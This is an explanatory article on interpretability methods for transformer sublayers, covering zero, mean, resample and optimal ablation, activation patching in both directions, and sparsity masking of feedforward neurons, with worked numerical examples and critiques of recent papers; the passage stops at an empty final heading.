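# Replacing transformer sublayers with sparse or swapped activations to find what a model depends on

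## Transformer sublayers and what it means to depend on one

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and almost every current large language model is one. It has a stack of layers, each containing an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and a feedforward sublayer (also called the FFN or MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Training doesn't assign a job to any particular sublayer, so researchers have to find out afterwards which ones a given behaviour relies on. One way is to replace a sublayer's activations (the values it computes) with a sparser version of them or with activations from elsewhere, and measure how much the model's output changes. Interpretability researchers do this to explain how a model reaches its answers, and efficiency researchers do it to learn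 how much computation they can leave out.

### What a sublayer reads and writes

The model first turns each token into a vector. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every sublayer adds its output. Write $x^l$ for the stream as it enters layer $l$. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, give the two updates as

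$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{Attn}^l(x^l)$$

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

These equations leave out normalisation, which most models use to rescale each sublayer's input. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum, the logits are also a sum if normalisation is ignored. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) splits the logits into one term for each attention head, one for each feedforward sublayer and one for the original token vector.

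Not every model runs its sublayers in this order. Oskin (2026) points out in *Through the Looking Glass* that the Pythia models, which are common in interpretability work, feed both sublayers of a layer the same input. Overwriting the attention output of layer 5 in a Pythia model therefore cannot change the feedforward output of layer 5, though it can in a model that follows the equations above.

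An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run side by side. At position $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$ from the stream and compares it with a key vector $k_j$ from every position $j$ up to $i$. The comparisons become attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. Each position also supplies a value vector $v_j$, and the head writes the weighted average of these values, after multiplying it by an output matrix $W_O$:

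$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vector. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three positions, the average is $0.7v_1 + 0.2v_2 + 0.1v_3$. Each weight determines how much information comes from a position, and that position's value vector carries the information. The sublayer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs.

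A feedforward sublayer multiplies the stream vector by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, which typically gives a list of numbers four times as long, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each number. The results are the activations $n_u$ of the hidden neurons. A second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ maps them back to the width of the stream:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sigma(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}} = \sum_u n_u w_u$$

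where $w_u$ is the row of $W_{\text{out}}$ that belongs to neuron $u$. A neuron whose activation is zero adds nothing to the sum, and this is what makes it possible to run the sublayer on only some of its neurons.

Many recent models use a gated version with a third matrix:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot (xW_{\text{in}})\big)\,W_{\text{out}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. A gated neuron's activation is the product of two values computed from the stream, so it is small whenever either value is small, and it can be strongly negative. Oskin found that nearly half of the components carrying a prediction in gated models have negative activations. Anyone who keeps only the largest activations of such a sublayer should therefore rank them by absolute value.

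### The intervention and its effect

The basic procedure has hardly any moving parts. Run the model on a prompt and record the activation $o$ of the sublayer under study. Run it again, and at the point where the sublayer would produce $o$, write a substitute $\tilde{o}$ in its place. Let every later layer compute its own output from the altered stream, and compare the two results. If $F$ is any number read off the model's output, the effect is

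$$\Delta F = F(\text{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

The "do" notation comes from causal inference and marks a value that the experimenter forces on the system. The order of subtraction varies between papers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the altered run from the normal one, so the same damage has the opposite sign in its formula.

The substitute may be zero, an average, or an activation from another prompt, and the choice affects the results. In a sparse replacement, the substitute is $o$ with most of its entries set to zero. The experimenter must also choose whether to overwrite the activation at one token position or at all of them.

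A typical swap uses three runs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which the first run processes the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the second processes a corrupted prompt with the Colosseum as its subject. The third run processes the corrupted prompt again, with one activation replaced by its value from the clean run. If the model outputs "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, that activation matters for the answer.

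If the later layers recompute, $\Delta F$ is a total effect that includes all downstream changes. It can differ considerably from the sublayer's direct contribution to the logits. When Oskin removed the neurons and attention channels that contributed most to a prediction, the target logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of their direct contributions, because the remaining components computed something different without them.

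### Putting a number on the change

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the unaltered model gives Paris 0.70, Rome 0.20 and London 0.10. Overwriting one sublayer changes these probabilities to 0.35, 0.50 and 0.15. These invented numbers are enough to calculate all the usual measures.

| Measure | Definition | Unaltered | Overwritten | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
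| Loss | $-\ln$ of the correct token's probability | 0.36 | 1.05 | +0.69 |
| KL divergence | $\sum P \ln(P/Q)$, with $P$ the unaltered and $Q$ the altered distribution | 0 | 0.26 | +0.26 |
| Logit difference | logit of Paris minus logit of Rome | 1.25 | −0.36 | −1.61 |
| Accuracy | 1 if the top token is correct, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Normalised recovery | logit difference rescaled so that the clean run is 1 and the corrupted run is 0 | 1 | 0.36 | −0.64 |

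Papers average these quantities over many predictions. They often report loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which here rises from 1.43 to 2.86. The logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it can be read off the distributions directly. Normalised recovery needs one more run, and the table assumes that the Colosseum prompt gives the mirror image, Paris 0.20 and Rome 0.70, for a logit difference of −1.25. The formula is then

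$$\frac{LD_{\text{altered}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{-0.36 + 1.25}{1.25 + 1.25} \approx 0.36$$

The measures can disagree about whether an intervention had any effect. A different intervention might yield probabilities of 0.49 for Paris, 0.14 for Rome and 0.37 for London. Accuracy and the logit difference would not change, since Paris would still be the most likely answer and 3.5 times as likely as Rome. But the loss would rise by 0.36, and the KL divergence would be 0.19, not far below its value in the table. Whether that sublayer "matters" therefore depends on whether one is measuring the preference for Paris over Rome or the whole distribution.

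Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most when measures conflict. Sublayers add to the stream, and the logits are close to linear in the stream, so a fixed contribution changes the logit difference by about the same amount regardless of what else is in the stream. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge that damage to the model can look like recovery when measured by the logit difference. An intervention that reduced the model to uniform guessing would bring the logit difference to zero, which scores 0.5 on the scale above.

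Accuracy can miss large effects of an intervention. In the name-completion task that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses, the average logit difference is about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. An intervention could reduce that difference to 0.5, an 86 percent drop, without changing the answer. The raw logit of the correct token is also a poor measure, because removing components shrinks the final stream vector, so the last normalisation divides by a smaller number and all the logits inflate together. Oskin therefore uses the margin between the target and its strongest competitor, which cancels any shift common to all logits.

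### Necessity, sufficiency and replaceability

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when only that component is kept or restored. The direction of a swap determines which property it tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls the two directions noising and denoising. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test necessity, while denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test sufficiency.

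Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer detects the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". Noising either one breaks the completion, so both are necessary. Denoising only the head does not restore the completion, because the corrupted prompt is also missing "Peace". Denoising only the neuron does restore it, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps, including the copying. If two heads can each do the same job, each is sufficient but not necessary, because denoising either one restores the output and noising only one leaves it unchanged.

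Keeping only a few components and deleting the rest is a harsher test than restoring one. Oskin ran both this test and a removal test on a twelve-layer model whose 46,080 components are single hidden neurons and single channels of attention heads. Removing the top contributors changed the predicted token after a median of 13 removals. Keeping a median of 8 components at the position of the prediction, and zeroing all others there, was enough to reproduce the token. Eight random components did not reproduce it for any of 115 predictions.

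Both numbers have caveats. The 13 have to be removed together, so the test does not establish that each is indispensable. The search for the 8 uses the known answer and leaves all other positions running normally, and zeroing the rest also removes the support for rival tokens. A prediction can also have more than one such set. When Oskin started the search from a random point, a fifth of the resulting sets shared no members with the original.

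These tests all measure dependence in a finished model, meaning what it loses immediately under an intervention. Replaceability is judged by the loss that remains after retraining the model around the change, and the two measures can differ widely. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to three-digit numbers and measured accuracy as the share of output digits the model got right. One version used a mixture of experts, a feedforward sublayer split into four smaller ones with a router that sends each token to one of them. It reached 100 percent accuracy, but zeroing its attention output cut that to 16.8 percent, so the trained model depends heavily on attention. When they instead froze the attention weights at their random starting values and trained the feedforward part around them, the model again reached 100 percent. Random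 attention still mixes information between positions, so the result shows that what attention had learned was replaceable in this toy task, not that attention itself was.

### Why take a whole sublayer

A sublayer is a coarse unit. Oskin's twelve-layer model has 24 sublayers, compared with 144 attention heads, or 46,080 components if every neuron and head channel is counted separately. Overwriting each unit once takes one altered run per unit for each prompt. Testing pairs, which is necessary if either unit can stand in for the other, takes 276 runs per prompt for sublayers and more than a billion for the smallest components. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of search, has a coarse setting and a fine one that takes more computation. The coarse setting scores individual attention heads but whole feedforward sublayers, and this difference in unit size affects any comparison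 between the two.

Using a unit as coarse as a sublayer has other advantages. The model already computes a sublayer's output vector, whereas finding meaningful directions that do not line up with single neurons requires training an extra module, as Mueller and colleagues note. Engineers can also skip or approximate a sublayer to save computation.

A drawback of replacing a whole sublayer is that a single number summarizes everything it does. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that consistently lower performance on a task. If such a head shares a sublayer with a helpful one, their effects offset each other, so a sublayer with an effect near zero may contain two heads with strong effects. A large effect can also be uninformative. Zhang and Nanda set aside the large effects they saw in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL because the first feedforward sublayer in GPT-2 strongly influences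 the output whatever the task.

Overwriting a sublayer's output changes the input to every later sublayer, so the result does not show which of them depend on that output. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much difference this can make in Pythia models performing a copying task. They selected a small set of connections between components and tested the model with only those connections intact. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they instead kept all outgoing connections of the same components.

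## Removing a sublayer's output or swapping in another

Every substitute destroys what a sublayer computed for the current prompt, but substitutes differ in what else they destroy and in what they put in its place. To compare them, it helps to write the sublayer's output on prompt $x$ as the sum of two parts:

$$o(x) = \mu + c(x)$$

A sublayer's output on input $x$ can be written as $o = \mu + c(x)$, where $\mu$ is the average output over a dataset and $c(x)$ is the deviation specific to $x$. Overwriting $o$ does not change what earlier sublayers added to the residual stream, so later layers can still use it.

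### Zero, the mean, or a random prompt's activation

Zero ablation removes both $\mu$ and $c(x)$. Later layers trained on streams that always contained $\mu$, so some of the damage comes from removing $\mu$ and has nothing to do with the prompt.

Mean ablation replaces a sublayer's output with its dataset average $\mu$, which removes only $c(x)$, the output's deviation from that average. An average over prompts from a single task keeps whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word is a name, while an average over general text mostly loses it. The mean may also be a vector that the sublayer never produces. For example, if a sublayer writes one vector for singular subjects and another for plural ones, their average represents neither singular nor plural.

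Resample ablation replaces the sublayer's output $o(x)$ with $o(x')$, its output on a random other prompt $x'$. This keeps $\mu$ but replaces $c(x)$ with $c(x')$. The sublayer does produce $o(x')$ on a real prompt, but this vector can conflict with the rest of the stream, which still encodes $x$.

The choice of replacement can change how harmful an ablation looks, even when the prompt-specific part of the sublayer's output matters equally. Suppose the output is $o = \mu + c(x)$, where $\mu$ is its mean over prompts and $c(x)$ is the deviation for prompt $x$, and the output measure $F$ responds linearly to $o$ along a fixed direction $u$. Let $C$ be the average of $(u \cdot c(x))^2$ and let $N = (u \cdot \mu)^2$. The average squared change in $F$ is then $C + N$ for zero ablation, $C$ for mean ablation and $2C$ for resampling, because the difference between two independent deviations has twice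 the variance of one. With $C = 1$ and $N = 4$, zero ablation looks five times as harmful as mean ablation. With $C = 1$ and $N = 0$, the two agree, and resampling looks twice as harmful as either.

Replacing a sublayer's output can damage the model's performance in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt. Spoofing occurs when the substitute makes later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one, or unlike anything in training.

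### The constant that does least damage

To isolate deletion, Li and Janson look for the fixed vector that hurts the model least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, L\big(M(x;\, o \leftarrow a),\; M(x)\big)$$

$M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M(x; o \leftarrow a)$ is its prediction with the activation overwritten by $a$, and $L$ measures the distance between them. No substitute chosen independently of the prompt has a lower expected loss than $a^*$, because the expected loss of a randomly drawn substitute is an average over fixed vectors, each of which does at least as much damage as $a^*$. Like those substitutes, $a^*$ contains no information about the individual prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond what $a^*$ causes to spoofing.

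The comparison used indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The model was GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers and 124 million parameters, and the components were its attention heads and feedforward sublayers. The method in the last row of the table uses a contrasting prompt, in which other names replace the original ones.

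| Substitute | Damage from the best constant as a share of this substitute's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with the contrasting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random other prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Contrasting prompt | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as replacing the output with the best constant. The choice of replacement also changes which components look important, since the ranking from zero ablation agrees least with the ranking from contrasting prompts. Resampling did slightly less than twice as much damage as replacing the output with its mean, which is about what the linear calculation predicts.

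The constant $a^*$ has no formula, so it has to be fitted by gradient descent, starting from the mean. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on held-out prompts has not improved for 150 steps. It minimises the loss on the task's correct answers, whereas Li and Janson minimise the distance from the model's normal predictions. A constant fitted to the correct answers may therefore compensate for some of the model's mistakes.

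Optimal ablation, like mean ablation over the same task, can miss a sublayer that the model depends on. If a sublayer writes exactly the same vector on every prompt of the task, the constant that replaces its output can be that same vector, so the measured damage is zero even if the model would fail without it. Li and Janson would count the harm from removing such a vector as spoofing, but for someone deciding whether to delete the sublayer, the harm reflects a real dependence.

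### A contrasting prompt, patched in two directions

A well-chosen contrasting prompt differs from the original in only one respect. In the IOI example, the substitute keeps the sentence structure and word order and loses only the identity of the names, so it conflicts little with the rest of the residual stream. The method needs pairs of prompts that line up token by token, and Li and Janson note that some behaviours may not allow such pairs. The substitute also depends on the original prompt, so it can leak information that helps with the task.

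Activation patching, the three-run procedure from the Eiffel Tower example, applies this kind of substitution at many places in the network. The researcher stores the activations of the clean and corrupted runs at every sublayer and position, then does one patched run for each place. Patching clean into corrupted (denoising) measures how much of the clean answer returns, and so tests sufficiency. Patching corrupted into clean (noising) measures how much of it disappears, and so tests necessity. If components simply added their contributions, the two directions would give the same number. They come apart when later layers combine components in other ways, as in this invented case of two sublayers with equal roles, where 1 stands for the full difference between the clean and corrupted runs:

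| How later layers use the two outputs | Recovery from patching one clean output | Loss from patching one corrupted output |
|---|---|---|
| They add them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 |
| They need both | 0 | 1 |

Patching a sublayer's clean output into a corrupted run gives zero recovery both when the sublayer does nothing and when the model needs it together with a second sublayer that is still corrupted, so a researcher who patches only in this direction can't tell the two cases apart.

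### Brackets and common causes

In very small models, researchers can check patching results against a task they fully understand. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on balanced bracket sequences. The basic version used 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to retrieve the type of the most recent bracket that is still open.

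They made the corrupted sequences by changing the type of one opening bracket, and kept those for which the model then predicted the wrong closing bracket. At one position in the corrupted run, they replaced the whole residual stream with the one from the clean run. They did this at five checkpoints, one after the embedding and one after each of the four sublayers. At the position where the model predicts the closing bracket, recovery was 0 at every checkpoint up to the end of the first layer, then jumped to 1 right after attention in the second layer (layer 1 in the paper, which numbers layers from 0).

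After the last attention sublayer, no other position can influence this one, so a clean stream there must produce the clean output. The 1 was therefore guaranteed, and Sharma and colleagues themselves call it an architectural identity. The 0 just before it is informative because it shows that the position had not yet received any usable information about the bracket type, and that second-layer attention supplied it.

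A separate test showed that this retrieval is necessary. In four harder versions of the task, Sharma and colleagues blocked attention from the closing position to the matching opening bracket. Accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart fell by 0.967 on average, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random connection. However, one additional training run produced a model with similar accuracy that did the retrieval in the first layer instead.

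The patching evidence is weaker in the same paper's test on simple sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. The reported recovery is 0.000 after the embedding and 1.000 after second-layer attention, but the whole first layer lies between those two checkpoints. By blocking connections, Sharma and colleagues found that first-layer attention carried part of the information in one of the four models. Blocking only the second-layer connection did not break that model, but blocking the connections in both layers did.

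In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) moved the output of an attention sublayer rather than the whole residual stream. They trained 45 two-layer models, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three tokens. One token represents a cause with two possible values, and the other two represent effects that each match the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. The tokens come in random order, so a model that has seen only effects has to estimate the cause from them.

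Each patching test used a base sequence and a donor sequence whose final groups differed only in the last token seen so far. Mohammadpour and Franke replaced one attention output at that token with the donor's and measured how far the logits $\ell$ moved from the base run towards the donor run:

$$R = \frac{\langle \ell_{\text{patch}} - \ell_{\text{base}},\; \ell_{\text{donor}} - \ell_{\text{base}} \rangle}{\lVert \ell_{\text{donor}} - \ell_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}$$

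A value of 0 means the patch did not move the logits towards the donor's, and 1 means it moved them all the way there. Both sequences are ordinary inputs here, so neither is corrupted.

In each model, one attention sublayer was sparse, concentrating its weights on few positions, while the other spread them widely. The sparse sublayer was in the first layer in 31 models and in the second layer in 14. In both groups, patching the sparse sublayer recovered a large fraction of the difference, and patching the other recovered almost nothing. Patching both was no better than patching the sparse one alone. The sparsity emerged in training, since Mohammadpour and Franke did not remove any attention weights.

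Recovery from the sparse sublayer stayed below 1 because the base and donor sequences differ in the token at the patched position. That token's own vector is already in the residual stream and bypasses attention. Patching this bypass alone recovered 0.469. In the bracket task, the changed token was at an earlier position, so recovery could be zero until attention copied its information to the patched position.

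The two tasks also use attention differently. In the bracket models, the prediction depends on attention finding the right position. In the common-cause models, the sparse sublayer's attention weights depend only on position, and it roughly averages the tokens it reads, so all the information about their values comes from the value vectors. Swapping an attention sublayer's output does not distinguish these cases, because the output combines the attention weights and value vectors.

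All 45 models had the same architecture. They differed only in random seed and in which context had some sequences withheld from training, but the working attention sublayer was not always in the same layer. A patching result from one trained model is therefore weak evidence about where another model of the same design does the same job.

### Activations from another layer

The substitute can also come from a different layer processing the same prompt. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, after fine-tuning all three to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules with "true", "false" or "unknown".

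Replacing the entire residual stream leaving one layer with the stream leaving another is a larger intervention than replacing one sublayer's output. Using the stream from an earlier layer skips the layers in between, while using the stream from a later layer runs them twice. Both swaps preserve information about the prompt but change how much processing it has undergone. A harmless swap therefore suggests that the model can do without the intermediate layers, or can repeat them, on that prompt.

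In GPT-2 and Gemma, the middle layers were hardest to replace with other layers, while in DeepSeek, deeper layers were more interchangeable. Layers were also less interchangeable on conditional rules ("if someone is nice, they are happy") than on universal ones ("all blue things are nice"). These results show a pattern but not its measured size, because Chauhan and colleagues present them only as heatmaps. They also call the plotted quantity a correlation in the caption, although they define it as a difference in logits in the method.

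They also swapped activations between prompts. They replaced the activation of a rule's final word, such as "happy", with that of "great" from another prompt, and checked whether the model answered as if the rule ended in "great". For conditional rules in GPT-2, this worked on about 50 percent of prompts in the first layer but only about 5 percent by layer 6. A plausible reason is that later positions had already received information about the original word, so replacing the activation at that word's position rarely changed the answer.

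For universal rules, the rate never fell below about 40 percent in any layer of any of the three models. Chauhan and colleagues interpret the flat curves in DeepSeek and Gemma as a sign that the models return to the rule in every layer. But a swap with no effect would also give a flat 40 percent if the model's normal answer already matched the expected one that often, which is plausible with only three possible answers.

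Chauhan and colleagues also set the stream to zero at selected tokens. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the periods and the question mark were both necessary and sufficient for correct answers. This held in one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and in none of Gemma's. Zero isn't a neutral substitute, as a result from GPT-2's layer 4 shows. Zeroing only the periods there made accuracy low, but zeroing everything except the question mark, including the periods, left it high. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark's information.

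### Separating content from presence

A sublayer can matter because it carries information about the prompt, or because later layers need it to write something, whatever the prompt. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, try to separate these roles by comparing a swap with zero ablation of the same sublayer. They take $Y$, the logit difference between the correct answer and a wrong one, and compute two scores:

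$$ST_{\text{swap}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2\big]}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}, \qquad ST_{\text{zero}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{zero}})^2\big]}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}$$

The swap score takes its form from Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in an output is due to one input. The squared difference in $Y$ between two unrelated prompts averages $2\,\text{Var}(Y)$, so a swap score of 1 means that swapping this one activation changes the output as much as replacing the whole prompt would.

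The contrast between the scores is $\delta = ST_{\text{swap}} - ST_{\text{zero}}$. Under the linear model from earlier, with $C$ for the prompt-specific part and $N$ for the constant part, it works out as

$$\delta = \frac{2C}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)} - \frac{C + N}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)} = \frac{C - N}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}$$

When $\delta$ is positive, the model depends mainly on the prompt-specific part of the sublayer's output, and Guo and colleagues call such a sublayer a content channel. When $\delta$ is negative, the model depends mainly on the constant part.

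The experiment used 500 pairs of prompts per task, with interventions at the last token. Each donor came from the ten prompts most similar to the original in $Y$ and in how strongly each layer directly contributed to the logits. On factual recall in GPT-2 small, the first feedforward sublayer had the highest swap score of all 24 sublayers, while zero ablation ranked it ninth. Its swap score was 0.181, with $\delta = 0.103$, so the swap did 2.31 times as much damage as deletion. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in output from a sentence about where the Cologne Carnival takes place moved "Yahoo" from first to 95th place among the predicted tokens.

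The roles reversed on IOI, where the contrast for the first feedforward sublayer became negative and late attention had the largest positive values. Guo and colleagues conclude that a sublayer's role depends on the task.

In the linear model, the ratio of the swap score to the deletion score is $2C/(C+N)$, which equals 2 when the constant part is zero. Guo and colleagues' simulation of that case gives 1.035 for the swap and 0.501 for deletion. Most of the measured ratio of 2.31 is therefore what one would expect from any sublayer whose output varies with the prompt and has little constant effect, even if wrong content is not especially disruptive.

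Their control experiments raise further doubts:

- Replacing the first feedforward sublayer's output with random noise scored 0.101, more than half the score of the matched swap. Some of the swap's effect may thus be general disruption. Guo and colleagues treat scores above 1 as a warning that an intervention has pushed the model into an unnatural state, but this threshold would not have flagged the noise.
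- Mean ablation ranked the same sublayer first. What overlooked it was zero ablation, not deletion in general.
- Guo and colleagues describe mean ablation as gentler than zero ablation, yet their numbers imply the opposite, with scores of 0.103 for the mean and 0.078 for zero on the same pairs. The linear model does not allow this, so the split into $C$ and $N$ is at best approximate here.
- In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the sublayer with the largest swap effect was first-layer attention, and its $\delta$ was strongly negative. By the method's own rule, that is not a content channel. The first feedforward sublayer fits the description better, with a swap-to-zero ratio of 5.37.

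The ranking did help in a test of whether a few sublayers are enough for factual recall. Guo and colleagues kept only the top two sublayers in GPT-2 small, the first feedforward sublayer and attention in layer 9, and zeroed the other 22. The model kept 70.0 percent top-1 accuracy, compared with 57.4 percent when they chose the two sublayers by zero ablation.

Swaps can also show what kind of content a sublayer carries, if the experimenter controls what the donor prompt has in common with the original. Guo and colleagues sorted pairs of factual prompts by whether they had the same subject, the same relation (such as "is a citizen of") or neither. At the first feedforward sublayer, the swap score was 0.214 when both differed, 0.172 when the subject was the same and 0.081 when the relation was the same. The sublayer's output at the last token therefore depends mostly on the relation. In layer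 9 attention, using the same subject cut the score from 0.067 to 0.014, while using the same relation made little difference.

This design requires the experimenter to guess the relevant factors beforehand. A swap graph avoids this by swapping a component's activations between every pair of prompts in a dataset. Each prompt is a node, and the link between two prompts is strong if the swap barely changes the output. A clustering algorithm then finds groups of prompts whose activations are interchangeable, and the researcher looks for what the prompts in each group have in common. If the component carries only the subject, each group would contain prompts about the same subject. With 100 prompts, the graph takes 9,900 altered runs per component. All prompts would fall into one group if the component had no influence on the output or if it wrote the same vector every time, so the researcher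 needs a separate ablation to distinguish the two cases.

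## Making a feedforward sublayer sparse

Zero ablation removes a feedforward sublayer's entire output. That output is a sum over hidden neurons, $\sum_u n_u w_u$, so an experimenter can also remove part of it by setting only some of the activations $n_u$ to zero. Measuring how much of the sum can be removed before predictions get worse shows whether the model relies on a few neurons at a time or on many small contributions.

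### Top-k, thresholds and the damage curve

Suppose a sublayer has eight hidden neurons, and on some token their activations are

$$(3.0,\; -0.1,\; 0.4,\; 2.0,\; 0,\; -0.2,\; 0.3,\; 0.1)$$

Top-k masking keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. With $k=2$, it keeps 3.0 and 2.0, which are 25 percent of the eight entries. The squares of all eight entries sum to 13.31, and the six dropped entries contribute 0.31 of that, or 2.3 percent.

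Threshold masking fixes a cutoff instead of a count. A cutoff of 0.25 keeps four entries here but might keep one or six on the next token, so it sets only the average share kept. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2025) introduce one such method, TEAL, in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*. They run the model on generic text beforehand and choose the cutoff below which the desired fraction of entries falls.

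A third rule, top-p, keeps the fewest entries whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction $p$ of the total. The absolute values above sum to 6.1, so $p=0.8$ keeps two entries and $p=0.9$ keeps four. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule because it needs no calibration text. The paper summarises a model's tolerance by its critical sparsity, the largest share of entries that can be removed while the model keeps at least 99 percent of its original accuracy.

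To study a single sublayer, the experimenter masks only layer $l$, lets the later layers recompute, and repeats this for a range of shares kept $s$. The result is a damage curve:

$$D_l(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss with share } s \text{ kept in layer } l\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss of the unaltered model}\big]$$

The curve is zero at $s=1$, and at $s=0$ it equals the effect of zero ablation, apart from any constant bias the sublayer adds. Zeroing the sublayer might raise the loss by 0.5 in each of two layers, while keeping 10 percent of its neurons raises the loss by only 0.02 in the first layer but 0.3 in the second. The model depends on both sublayers, but in the first layer a few neurons per token account for nearly all of the sublayer's effect on the loss. If the curve stays near zero all the way to $s=0$, the model hardly needs that sublayer, however its activity is distributed.

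### Size and contribution

A neuron with a small activation can still make a large contribution, because the length of the vector $n_u w_u$ also depends on $w_u$. Suppose $w_u$ has length 15 for the neuron with activation 0.4 and length 1 for the other seven. That neuron adds a vector of length 6, which is more than the two neurons with the largest activations add together. If the rows are at right angles to one another, top-2 masking drops 74 percent of the squared length of the output instead of 2.3 percent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for TEAL but rank by activation size anyway, because it worked well in their tests.

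Multiplying $|n_u|$ by the length of $w_u$ would fix this example, but it still ignores the direction of $w_u$ and what later layers do with it. A gradient takes both into account. If $F$ is the output measure, removing neuron $u$ lowers $F$ by approximately

$$n_u \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial n_u}$$

Computing this score for every neuron takes one forward and one backward pass. However, the score is a linear estimate of the effect of removing one neuron at a time, while masking removes thousands together.

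In *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues compared ranking by magnitude with ranking by the gradient score, using the log probability of the next generated token as $F$. They switched off feedforward neurons and whole attention heads at the same rate, then scored the model's answers to a set of questions by BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference answers. Llama-3-8B scored 26.5 with everything on. With 40 percent kept, it scored 12.0 when ranked by magnitude and 3.6 when ranked by the gradient score. The gradient score, though more refined, did worse at every share kept from 20 to 80 percent.

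Song and colleagues attribute this to interactions: switching off neurons in one layer changes the scores of neurons in later layers. They add a correction for it,

$$n_u g_u + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|n_u| \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_v g_v^2}, \qquad g_u = \frac{\partial F}{\partial n_u}$$

and the score at 40 percent kept rises to 21.7. The square root is the same for every neuron in a layer, so the correction amounts to mixing magnitude back into the ranking. With gradients of similar size across the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Phi-2, another of their models, the second term would be about 50 times the first, and the corrected ranking would be almost the ranking by magnitude. Yet the two rankings perform very differently on Phi-2 as well. Either a few neurons have most of the gradient, or the runs differ in some other way.

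Song and colleagues masked only the feedforward sublayers of Phi-2, keeping 20 percent of the neurons. The model scored 27.3 when they chose neurons by the corrected ranking and 13.1 when they chose them by magnitude, compared with 33.9 for the full model. The loss with the corrected ranking is 6.6 points, or 19 percent of the original score, though they describe it as under 5 percent.

Selecting neurons by contribution also changes what the test measures. The corrected score keeps its sign, so neurons that make the next token less likely tend to be removed first. Llama-3-8B scored 29.3 with 90 percent of neurons kept, which is better than the unmasked model. A curve built this way combines the damage from losing neurons with the benefit of removing those that oppose the next token, which the experimenter has already used to choose the mask.

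### True zeros and near zeros

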